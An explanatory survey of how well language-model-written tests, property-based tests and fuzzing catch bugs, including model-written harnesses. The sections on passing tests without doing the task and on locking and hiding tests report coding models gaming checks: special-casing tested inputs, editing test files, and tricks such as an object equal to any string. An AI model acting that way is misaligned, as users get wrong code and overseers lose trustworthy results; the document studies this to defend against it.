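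This makes failures hard to interpret. On the buggy code, about 19% of the tests failed, but only 3% of all tests caught the bug, so roughly 85% of the failures were false alarms. Every method in the study had a bug, so the share of false alarms would be even larger in ordinary code, where most methods are probably correct. After each failure, a developer or an agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. If they change a correct test to match buggy code, the test will then pass only if the code keeps the bug.

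### How many bugs do model-written tests catch?

In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had access to descriptions of 29 real Python bugs and the patches that fixed them, and its tests caught 20 of the bugs (69%). The projects' existing human tests, written before the bugs were known or without reference to them, caught 5 (17%). The result shows that a model can write a useful test to stop a bug from coming back once somebody has found and fixed it, but not that the model would have found the bug. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues expect the model's advantage to disappear without the descriptions and patches.

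The study gives another reason to distrust coverage. On a larger set of tasks, the model's tests ran 88.5% of the lines, compared with 84.8% for the human tests. Branch coverage and mutation score were better guides when Zhao and colleagues compared tests that different models wrote from correct code. Each had a correlation of about 0.86 with the share of real bugs caught. The number of tests was a much poorer guide.

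Models did worse without a known fix to work from. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming-contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. They had three open models, including DeepSeek-V3, write 50 tests per problem. Many of the tests had wrong expected outputs. After the researchers removed the invalid tests, the remaining ones often detected less than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they detected all of them for fewer than 10% of problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily.

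A correct reference program can supply the expected outputs, but Ma and colleagues found that detection still levels off as the number of tests grows. Fifty independent tests, each with a 10% chance of catching a particular wrong program, would catch it 99.5% of the time. Generated tests tend to catch the same errors, though. If ρ is the average correlation between their results, n tests are worth only about this many independent ones:

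n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, 50 tests are equivalent to about 14.5 independent ones and catch the program about 78% of the time. As n grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, or 20, so even an unlimited number of such tests would catch it only about 88% of the time. A few tests of a different kind could be more useful than thousands of similar ones.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

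Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program runs the tests, and training makes the kinds of attempts that pass more likely. The reward doesn't depend on how the code passes. Suppose the shop's tests are now correct and check orders of $20, $50 and $60. This function passes all three:

```python
def ships_free(total):
    return total in (50, 60)
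```

It also charges for shipping on a $75 order. Writing code that recognizes the tested inputs is called special-casing. If the model can edit the test file, it can also change the expected values or delete the tests. Weak tests make such shortcuts more rewarding. Ma and colleagues found that half the problems in CodeForces-CoTs, a collection of programming problems, had tests that missed known errors.

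It's often hard to tell a shortcut from an honest but wrong attempt. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the specification. In one version, they changed a single expected value, so that a count that should be 2 had to be 3. In the other, they kept the original test and added one that required a different answer for the same input. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A model could therefore pass only by violating the specification or changing the tests.

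The benchmark uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 harder contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests, and for the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that neither the original human fix nor the unchanged code could pass them.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed value.

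Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing. In one Django task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string, so both comparisons succeeded. In another Django task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter that made the program return a different database name the second time the test called it.

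These rates come from tasks that no model could pass honestly, so they don't tell us how often models take shortcuts in ordinary work. They also describe models from 2025, which newer ones have replaced. And a model may take the altered test for a clarification of what the user wants. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one such change as preserving compatibility with older code, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. Contradictory tests leave less room for this kind of misunderstanding. Whether or not the model misunderstands, the user gets code that passes the tests but does the wrong thing.

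The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones that told it to stop. With the strict instructions, o3's rate was still 33%. On SWE-bench, they only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

### Writing the tests before the code

A simple way to stop a model copying expected values from buggy code is to have it write the tests first. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis compared the two orders in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three sets of Python problems. They collected wrong solutions and asked the models to write tests, either in a conversation where the model had supposedly written the faulty code or in a fresh one where it saw only the task description. The tests caught 14% of the bugs in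 the first case and 25% in the second.

Compared with showing the models only the description, adding the code lowered detection by 13 percentage points, and showing only the code lowered it by 15. The models apparently made little use of the description once they had the code. Asking them to reason step by step before writing the tests didn't help.

The difference seems to come from the tests' expected values. Tests based on the description often triggered the buggy behaviour less frequently than the others, but they were more likely to fail when they did. The number of tests doesn't explain the result. One prompting method led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write nearly twice as many tests, but they caught fewer bugs.

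Even in the better condition, the tests missed three quarters of the bugs. The researchers had kept the wrong solutions that were hardest to detect, so the miss rate would probably be lower for a typical mix. Writing the tests first also doesn't help if the model misreads the request. If it wrongly adds a shipping charge to a $50 order, it will write a test that expects the charge, and then write code that passes the test.

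If the code already exists, a model can describe what it is meant to do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. Zhao and colleagues found that this raised the average number of methods in which a model caught the bug from 45 to 73 out of 318. When the model was given the code along with the basic description, the average was only 52. Asking the model to look for likely mistakes before writing the description, and still withholding the code from the tests, raised the average to 87. Because the description comes from the code, it can still repeat the bug. The researchers read the improved descriptions by two models and found the original bug preserved in 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's.

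### Giving the tests to a different model

Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it interprets the task independently. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, it can pick up the coding agent's misreading from the code, the coding agent's explanation or the existing tests. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake without communicating, because they share its training data.

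The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to have a different model write the tests. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied how models repair programs after a library changes. Tests by Qwen3-8B, a small model, let through 24% of wrong repairs, while those from a separate test writer let through 7%. But when the researchers used each model's tests to check every model's repairs, the tests let through an average of 16% of wrong repairs by the same model and 19% of those by other models. The separate writer's advantage may therefore have come from being better at writing tests, rather than from being independent. If so, replacing a strong model with a weaker one for the sake of independence could make the checks worse.

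Cuadron and Gupta ran a similar experiment with their ten newer models. Each model examined 1,090 pairs of solutions, one wrong and one correct, without knowing who had written them. The models' tests failed the wrong solution and passed the correct one in only 4% to 19% of pairs, depending on the model. These were difficult cases, because the wrong solutions came from agents that had already declared them finished.

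A person may be a more independent tester than a second model. Ma and colleagues found that errors in model-written programs cluster together, while people's errors are more varied. Their method generates tests from correct and incorrect human solutions, and it detected about 91% of wrong submissions. But it needs earlier attempts at the same problem, which new software rarely has.

### Locking and hiding the tests

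Making the tests read-only prevents a model from editing them. In ImpossibleBench, this worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, and the models still did well on the original tasks. But a model that can read the tests can still write code that special-cases their inputs.

Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the impossible tasks to almost zero, which was nearly inevitable because a model can hardly match a wrong expected value it has never seen. Hiding them also made the models worse at the original tasks, since they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Zhong and colleagues also tried giving models a way to stop and ask for human help. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

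Hidden tests can still be weak or wrong. SWE-bench hides its tests, but SWE-ABS found that about a fifth of the passing patches were faulty. Somebody also has to write tests the agent hasn't seen and decide how much to tell the agent when a test fails.

In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, agents learned after each failed request only that verification had failed, and they got one chance to repair the code. With this feedback, the share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%, but the share in which an agent broke a previously passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Naming the tests helps an agent find the bug, but it also shows the agent which behaviour to special-case.

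## What does property-based testing find that chosen examples miss?

An agent can special-case a fixed list of test inputs, but that is much harder with property-based testing, because the tool generates new inputs on every run. For the shop, the general rule might be that if an order ships free, any larger order does too. With the Python library Hypothesis, the test looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

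@given(st.integers(0, 1000), st.integers(0, 1000))
def test_larger_orders_stay_free(a, b):
    small, large = min(a, b), max(a, b)
    if ships_free(small):
        assert ships_free(large)
```

The `@given` line is the generator, which describes the inputs to draw, and the last two lines state the property. By default, Hypothesis draws 100 pairs of totals and runs the test on each. The function that recognized only $50 and $60 fails when the smaller order is one of those and the larger is neither, such as $60 and $731.

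Hypothesis then shrinks the failing input by trying simpler values and keeping any that still fail. It can lower 731 to 61, so the programmer learns that a $60 order ships free and a $61 order doesn't. Shrinking doesn't always reach the simplest case, and here the tool may not find that $50 and $51 also fail.

The test could also miss this bug. If the tool draws both totals evenly from 0 to 1,000, only about 0.4% of pairs expose it. A run of 100 pairs would then have a 31% chance of catching it, and a run of 1,000 pairs would have a 98% chance. No number of pairs would catch the misreading of "$50 or more" as "more than $50", because that version also satisfies the rule.

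### Common kinds of property

One common property is the round trip, meaning that encoding a value and then decoding it should give back the original. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote a similar test for a function that splits a Python dictionary into chunks. The test joined the chunks and compared the result with the original dictionary. It failed because the function returned the first chunk over and over.

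Another kind of property limits the range of the output. The Wald distribution produces only positive numbers, so the agent checked whether NumPy, Python's main numerical library, ever drew a negative one from it. It sometimes did, because the calculation lost almost all its precision when subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The researchers' post, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, reports that their corrected formula reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

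A metamorphic property is a rule for how a known change to the input should affect the output. For example, sin(π − x) equals sin(x), so a tester can check a sine function without knowing the sine of any number.

### A second program as the oracle

If another program does the same job, a tester can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. This is called differential testing. Binary search has an obvious partner in linear search, which checks every element in turn and is slow but hard to get wrong:

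```java
// Both searches must agree on whether the sorted array contains target
static boolean agrees(int[] a, int target) {
    int fast = search(a, target);
    int slow = linearSearch(a, target);
    if (slow == -1) return fast == -1;
    return fast != -1 && a[fast] == target;
}
```

Requiring both searches to return the same position would be simpler but wrong. In the array [3, 3, 3], linear search finds a 3 at position 0 and binary search finds one at position 1, and both answers are correct.

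Testers also need to design the generator carefully. If it drew ten array elements and the target evenly from all 32-bit integers, the array would contain the target only about twice in a billion tries. The test would then check almost only failed searches, so the generator should often pick the target from the array.

With that change, the test soon catches ordinary mistakes. The earlier mutant with `low < high` passed both unit tests but fails this one, and the tool can shrink the failing case to a search for 0 in the array [0].

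The test won't catch the overflow, which needs an array of more than a billion elements. Generators favour short lists so that tests finish quickly. QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that introduced property-based testing, caps list length with a size setting. *Notes on Hypothesis performance tuning* (2015) gives a default average of 25 elements. If list lengths followed a geometric distribution with that average, the chance of a list being long enough would be about 1 in 10^18,000,000. Such an array would also take up more than four gigabytes.

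QuickCheck also keeps the numbers it generates small. In *Property testing in depth* (2020), it runs 100 tests of the false claim that every integer is below 100, and they all pass.

A programmer could catch the overflow by moving the midpoint calculation into its own function and testing that the result lies between `low` and `high`. The test needs no array, and if the generator draws `low` and `high` evenly from all non-negative 32-bit integers, about half the pairs overflow. But the programmer has to think that one line of arithmetic deserves its own test.

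When two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, though someone still has to work out which. If both make the same mistake, comparing their outputs won't reveal it, just as tests won't reveal a bug when they are based on the same misreading as the code.

### Property tests compared with example tests

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025), the average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test. The comparison used the test suites of 40 projects. Of the mutations that property-based tests found, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs.

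The unit tests still found more in total, because the projects had far more of them. Of the 1,610 mutations detected in that study, unit tests found 1,365 and property-based tests found 467, according to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026). Only the property-based tests caught the remaining 245 or so.

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, compared property-based tests with example tests when a model writes both. They ran a larger set of tests on the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, and 21 solutions failed. They kept the 16 with clear edge-case bugs, such as mishandling zero or running too slowly on large inputs. Claude 4 Sonnet then wrote both kinds of test for each.

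Property-based tests and example tests each caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13. Only the property-based tests caught a slow Fibonacci function, because they tried values up to 100, where it ran out of time, while the example tests stopped at 35. Only the example tests caught a function that wrongly treated zero and negative numbers as prime. They tried 0, −1 and −7, while the property-based tests drew only numbers from 1 upwards. In both cases, the result depended on the range of inputs the model chose, and either style could have included the inputs that exposed the bug. Both styles missed two bugs that only very large numbers would trigger.

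Before counting, the researchers discarded 7 of 146 property-based tests (5%) and 48 of 468 example tests (10%) because they were incorrect. A developer using the raw output would therefore get more false alarms from the example tests. Sixteen bugs are too few to say which style is better, and the faulty programs were HumanEval's own solutions rather than code written by a model.

In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 365 seeded bugs in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that violate a documented rule but that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. They tested each model under two prompts. One was an open-ended request for a failing test, which led the models to write example tests. The other asked for property-based tests covering the documentation.

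With the second prompt, nine models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, at 83%, up from 77% with the open-ended prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39% to 81%, but mainly because it had stopped after finding one bug when the prompt asked only for a failing test. Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with property-based tests, falling from 50% to 42%.

Example tests and property-based tests failed for different reasons. In a sample of failed attempts, 59% of those with example tests had a wrong expected value, and 32% tested only a few inputs, none of which triggered the bug. In 62% of the failed attempts with property-based tests, the generator never produced the inputs that would have exposed the bug. With property-based testing, the model doesn't have to calculate an answer for each input, but it does have to describe the right inputs.

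### An agent that tested popular Python packages

Maaz and colleagues ran an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. For each module, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, and wrote and ran Hypothesis tests. When a test failed, it assessed whether the code or the test was at fault and wrote a report only if it judged the bug to be real.

It produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%. They would have sent 32% of the 50 to the package's maintainers. The other valid bugs were presumably too minor to report.

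The 56% is probably slightly high for the full set, because the researchers drew the sample from the 80% of reports that a model ranked highest. Deciding what counted as a bug was also hard. The two reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion.

When the same model ranked the reports more strictly, 18 of the 21 with a perfect score were valid. Not counting the time people spent checking reports, the whole run cost about $5,500, or roughly $10 per valid bug if 56% of all the reports were valid.

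### Databases, compilers and system software

Python functions are relatively easy to test because a test can call them directly. A database or compiler takes text in its own language, and most random text isn't a valid query or program. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, examined whether models can write properties and generators for such programs. They tested two programs in each of five domains:

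- deep learning libraries (JAX and PyTorch)
- databases (PostgreSQL and ArangoDB)
- system software (OpenSSH and the job scheduler cronie)
- compilers (GCC and Clang)
- engines that serve language models (vLLM and SGLang)

They compared two tools, Agentic-PBT and Proptest-AI. Agentic-PBT is the agent by Maaz and colleagues with small changes to its prompt. Proptest-AI, from the earlier study *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), gives a model the documentation and prompts it for up to five properties and then for tests, but never runs the tests. In that study, only 42% of the tests ran and passed, even with GPT-4, the best model.

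The researchers picked 30 features of each program at random and ran both tools with Claude Opus 5 and with GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper open-weight model. These are the results with Opus 5:

| | Agentic-PBT | Proptest-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 2,352 | 6,853 |
| Cost of writing them | $671 | $646 |
| Distinct failures | 627 | 1,298 |
| Real failures in a sample of 30 | 9 | 4 |

A test counted as valid if it could run, and the study didn't measure how many of the properties were correct. In samples of 30 failures from each tool, 70% of Agentic-PBT's and 87% of Proptest-AI's were false alarms, though samples this small could differ that much by chance. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Agentic-PBT wrote 1,633 valid tests for $13 and Proptest-AI wrote 5,479 for $1, but the tests reached less of the programs' code.

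Agentic-PBT's 30% isn't directly comparable with the 56% for Python packages, because the 56% is based on reports the agent chose to write and the 30% is based on failures from running its finished tests for longer.

In a separate bug hunt, the researchers ran Agentic-PBT with Opus 5 on 742 features. Another AI agent discarded what it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. They sent 180 reports to the programs' maintainers, who had confirmed 109 and rejected 3 when the study appeared. Of the confirmed bugs, 44 duplicated other people's reports and 65 were new, with at least one in each of the ten programs. Maintainers had fixed 23 of the new bugs.

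The low rejection rate shows that the filtering worked, not that the tests rarely raise false alarms. The researchers didn't check the failures that the second agent discarded, so some of them may have been real bugs.

Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a tool can't recognize without a rule that defines the right result. For example, `*/2` in cronie's weekday field means every second day from Sunday, so the job shouldn't run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared it with cronie's list of upcoming runs, which included midnight on a Monday.

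About 41% of the tests compared the output with another run or another implementation. One test rounded a memory address down to a multiple of 2, once while Clang compiled the program and once while the program ran. Position 1 should round down to 0. The running program read the byte at position 0, but the compile-time version read the byte at position 1.

The property appeared in the documentation for 78% of the tests and in the code for 14%. These are mature programs with detailed manuals. If a model had written both the code and its documentation, properties taken from the documentation could contain the same misreading as the code.

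### Properties that are too weak

The post by Maaz and colleagues illustrates property-based testing with a sort function and a test that each element of the result is no larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test. The faulty quicksort in the paper by Jing and colleagues, which drops repeated values, would also pass. Catching either bug requires testing a second property, that the output contains the same elements as the input, including repeats.

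According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), models often write trivial properties, such as a check that a function returns the right type. That evidence comes from older models. Even a trivial property can be useful, because it makes the tool run the code on many inputs. In the study by Ravi and Coblenz, tests that check types were among the most effective kinds.

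Some properties look strict but can't fail. Canedo studied an air traffic control simulator in which waiting aircraft fly a racetrack-shaped loop. A mutation changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24% too narrow. The property allowed an error of only 6%, but the test passed because it used the simulator's code, with the same wrong speed, to calculate the expected width. When the tests used the published flight procedure instead, they caught 8 more of 46 mutants.

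Of 366 mutants in that simulator, the property-based tests caught 3 that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests caught 64 that the property-based tests missed. One person wrote both sets of tests for a single system, so the results may not hold for other projects.

### Properties that the specification does not imply

A property can also require behavior that the code was never meant to have. Easter falls on a Sunday, so the agent by Maaz and colleagues reported a bug when the Python package dateutil gave other weekdays for Easter in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended and that the difference came from the calendar systems. The agent also treated a class called `LookupDict` in the requests library as an ordinary dictionary, since its name and code both suggest that it is one, but a maintainer had already told another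 user that it wasn't meant to behave that way.

The agent was instructed to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code. This reduces such false alarms but can't eliminate them, because some of what the developers intended isn't written down.

### Inputs that the generator never produces

A generator may be able to produce every valid input and still almost never produce the ones that matter. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that returns 0 half the time and otherwise generates another number in the same way and adds 1. The probability of getting n is 1/2^(n+1), so the probability of a number above 30 is 1/2^31, or about one in two billion. A tester would need about 6.4 billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one such number.

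Models also exclude important inputs by mistake. Jing and colleagues attributed 62% of failed attempts to the generator. In half of these, the model had filtered out the inputs that trigger the bug by using Hypothesis's `assume` function, which discards inputs that don't meet a condition. In the other half, it had chosen the wrong range of values.

Avoiding false alarms can make this worse. Agentic-PBT's prompt instructs the agent to prefer leaving out some valid inputs over including invalid ones. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent reported a failure in PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the calls that caused it, so running that test would not reveal the bug. Similarly, the agent's test of a PostgreSQL function skipped every query that the database rejected, so it could not detect when the database rejected a valid query.

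Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* advises programmers to allow the widest range of inputs for which the test should pass, and to leave the frequency of each value to the library. Ng and colleagues offer a stricter approach with Basalt, a library that lets programmers prove facts about a generator, such as a minimum probability that the inputs it produces have some feature. Other tools adjust the inputs during the run, based on which code earlier inputs reached.

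## What can fuzzing find, and where does it stop?

A fuzzer that adjusts its inputs in this way is coverage-guided. It starts from a pool of sample inputs and repeats a short loop:

```python
pool = list(sample_inputs)
covered = code_reached_by(pool)

while True:
    candidate = mutate(random.choice(pool))
    result = run(program, candidate)
    if result.failed:
        save(candidate)                  # an input that exposes a bug
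    elif result.code_reached - covered:  # it reached something new
        pool.append(candidate)
        covered |= result.code_reached
```

A mutation might flip a bit, insert or delete a few bytes, or join parts of two inputs. The compiler adds instrumentation that records which code each input reaches. Most inputs reach no new code, and the fuzzer discards them. It keeps the others and mutates them to try to get further into the program.

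The manual for libFuzzer, LLVM's fuzzer for C and C++, gives the example of a function that crashes only if its input starts with "HI!". Three random bytes match that about once in 16.8 million tries. But the function checks one character at a time, so an input starting with H runs a line that no earlier input ran, and the fuzzer keeps that input. The fuzzer then only has to find the I, and after that the exclamation mark. In the manual's log, the crash comes soon after input number 1,832.

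### Getting past a 32-bit check

Many programs start by comparing four bytes of the input with a fixed number and reject the input if they differ. Four random bytes pass this check about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) tries. At 10,000 tries a second, random guessing would take an average of five days. If the program checked two such numbers first, it would take about 58 million years.

Coverage alone doesn't help here, because the program compares all four bytes at once. An input with three correct bytes reaches no more code than an input with none. If the program compared the bytes one by one, changing a random byte of a four-byte input to a random value would correct the next byte once in 1,024 tries on average, so getting all four right would take about 4,096 tries.

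Fuzzers can get similar feedback by watching the comparison itself. libFuzzer has an optional setting that counts how many bits differ between the two compared values and treats each new count as new coverage. A random 32-bit value has about 16 bits wrong. When k bits are wrong, flipping a random one fixes an error with probability k/32, so the expected number of flips is

32/16 + 32/15 + … + 32/1 ≈ 108

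This assumes that the fuzzer always works from its closest input and changes only those four bytes. In a larger file, most of its mutations change other bytes, but the fuzzer still needs far fewer than 4.3 billion. The setting can halve the fuzzer's speed and make the pool several times larger. By default, libFuzzer instead uses the compared values to guide its mutations, which adds less overhead.

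Checksums are harder for a fuzzer to get past, because the correct value changes whenever the rest of the file does. LLVM recommends fuzzing a special build with these checks turned off.

### Harnesses and sanitizers

A fuzzer produces bytes, but a binary search needs a sorted array and a target. The programmer connects the two with a harness, a small function that turns the bytes into arguments and calls the code. In C, a harness for the binary search might look like this:

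```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 8) return 0;
    int n = size / 4 - 1;            // number of array elements
    int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    int target;
    memcpy(&target, data, 4);
    memcpy(a, data + 4, n * sizeof(int));
    sort(a, n);
    int found = search(a, n, target);
    free(a);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function thousands of times a second in the same process, so it has to be fast, accept any input and clean up after itself.

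A C program that reads one element past the end of an array often keeps running with whatever value it finds there. To catch such errors, the programmer only has to switch on AddressSanitizer, which checks each memory access and stops the program when it touches memory outside an allocated block or memory already freed. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which is just as easy to switch on, reports operations that the C standard leaves undefined, including signed integer overflow.

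With the overflow check on, the sanitizer would report the binary search bug as soon as `low + high` exceeded the integer limit, but only if the fuzzer ran the search on an array of more than 2^30 elements. Without sample inputs, libFuzzer generates inputs of at most 4,096 bytes, which this harness turns into at most 1,023 elements. If the programmer raised that cap, an array long enough to trigger the bug would take up about twice libFuzzer's default memory limit, so libFuzzer would report an out-of-memory error instead. Coverage feedback also does little to steer libFuzzer toward longer arrays, because a short array already runs every line.

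Testing the midpoint calculation by itself avoids all this in both fuzzing and property-based testing. With fuzzing, the programmer wouldn't have to write a property, because the sanitizer is the oracle.

Sanitizers don't check whether an answer is correct. If `search` returned −1 for every target, fuzzing with this harness would not catch the bug. The harness would need to compare each result with that of a linear search, as the property-based test does.

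### SAFuzz and model-written solutions

In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) fuzzed programs written by Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model. They gave the model 12 versions of the prompt for each of 96 problems from CSES, a collection of programming exercises, which produced 1,152 Java solutions. They used the official CSES tests to determine which solutions were wrong.

The same model also wrote the harnesses. It read each problem's stated limits, such as a maximum list length of a million numbers, and favoured inputs likely to strain the program. Each harness checked for crashes, runs that took too long, different outputs for the same input, and signs of integer overflow, such as a negative result from large positive numbers.

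SAFuzz's own contribution is a method for dividing fuzzing time among programs. A classifier uses six measures of each program's size and complexity, and eight risk scores assigned by a language model, to estimate the chance that the program is faulty. SAFuzz skips programs with a chance below 30% and divides the time among the rest in proportion to their chances. Given two minutes for three programs rated 80%, 40% and 20%, it would spend 80, 40 and 0 seconds on them.

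The researchers compared it with giving every program equal time, with an earlier tool called GreenFuzz that uses only the size and complexity measures, and with unit tests from a model-based generator, ChatUniTest. The test set had 336 faulty and 240 correct solutions:

| Method | Faulty solutions caught | Detection rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-time fuzzing | 245 | 73% | 337 |
| GreenFuzz | 232 | 69% | 243 |
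| SAFuzz | 226 | 67% | 141 |
| ChatUniTest | 163 | 49% | 69 |
| SAFuzz and ChatUniTest | 267 | 79% | 148 |

SAFuzz took less than half as long as plain fuzzing but caught slightly fewer bugs. It never ran 33 of the faulty programs, because its classifier had rated them safe.

The unit tests missed failures caused by running out of time or memory. A program that compares every item with every other takes 100 steps on a list of ten, so a typical unit test finishes instantly. On a million items it takes 10^12 steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. The fuzzing harnesses didn't check whether the answers were right, which is probably why adding the unit tests caught another 41 solutions.

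The paper's accuracy figures imply that equal-time fuzzing also flagged about 43 of the 240 correct solutions, the unit tests about 40, and SAFuzz about 11. They imply about 11 for the combination as well, which looks too low because the combination first rejects everything the unit tests flag.

The detection rates probably make fuzzing look more effective than it is. Six of the twelve prompts deliberately asked for bugs, and four of those six asked for failures that the harnesses are designed to detect: overflow, slow algorithms, deep recursion and invalid array indexes. The share of faulty solutions rose from 29% with the original prompts to 94% with the prompt that suggested a slow algorithm.

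### Compilers and other large AI-written programs

In early 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel (The Shape of Code, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, 2026). The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and, by Anthropic's count, passes 99% of a demanding test suite from GCC, an established compiler (*evaluating claude c compiler*, 2026).

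Random programs exposed far more errors. John Regehr's research group created Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs for testing compilers. In results that Regehr (2026) cites, the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have missed these errors. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, but Csmith can't, so testers compile its programs with two compilers and compare the results.

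Regehr ran YARPGen against the compiler, shrank each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix the bug. One of these short programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The first number fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer but not in a signed one, and many of the bugs involved confusing the two. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs ran overnight without an error, followed by about 200,000 from Csmith.

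The 3/n bound applies because these programs are random. With 95% confidence, the repaired compiler mistranslates at most about 15 in a million programs of the kind YARPGen generates. People write other kinds of programs, and Regehr expects more bugs outside the range of both tools. *CSMITHEDGE* explains that Csmith heavily restricts the form of its programs to avoid undefined behaviour, which may limit the bugs it can expose.

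When a model translates existing code, the original program can be the oracle. In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) tested three small fine-tuned models that translated 16 scientific applications from CUDA, a system for programming NVIDIA's graphics chips, to the more portable OpenMP. The researchers added harmless changes to the original code before translation, then ran both versions on generated inputs. In a simulation of neurons, they added some unused variables. The model sensibly removed them, but it also removed the next line, which counts down the time before a neuron can fire again. The translation compiled and gave the same output as the original on three of the developers' test inputs. For two of the applications, including this one, some models' translations nearly all compiled, but none were correct.

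A much larger translation used a stronger model and more testing. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The team now fuzzes every parser in the Rust version continuously. By the time of writing, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. That is a low yield per run, but it can't show that the port is better than the original because the team had fuzzed different parts of the Zig version.

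### Harnesses written by models

Writing harnesses takes time and knowledge of the library being tested, so it is an obvious job for a model. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, has a research system in which a model writes harnesses and sorts the crashes. The system has a collection of nearly 3,000 test programs.

A bad harness creates false alarms that are hard to recognize. Suppose it passes a library 50 bytes of data but gives the length as 100. AddressSanitizer will report an out-of-bounds read inside the library, although the mistake is in the harness. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, cite earlier work in which up to 94% of crash reports were false. When they contacted the maintainers of 50 projects about AI-generated harnesses, 58% never replied, and the main worry among those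 who did was more false reports.

The QuartetFuzz system checks each harness before fuzzing starts. The harness must have no bugs of its own, call the library's functions in a valid order, use only its public interface, and reach code where memory errors are possible. The model also writes inputs meant to break its own harness. These checks stopped 44 false crashes in generated harnesses. The researchers then sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects, whose maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected 2. The researchers report a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, which could still rise because the other 11 reports had no verdict.

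People make the same mistakes when they write harnesses. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 harnesses in use on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and found 53 defects, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. Repairing them exposed two bugs in the libraries, including a memory error in the encryption library OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old. On 100 harnesses that had passed the audit, the generated versions covered about as much code as the human-written ones. But models still make errors about how libraries work. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) attributes the remaining false alarms in its tests on 243 OSS-Fuzz targets to errors about what functions do and which part of a program must free which memory.

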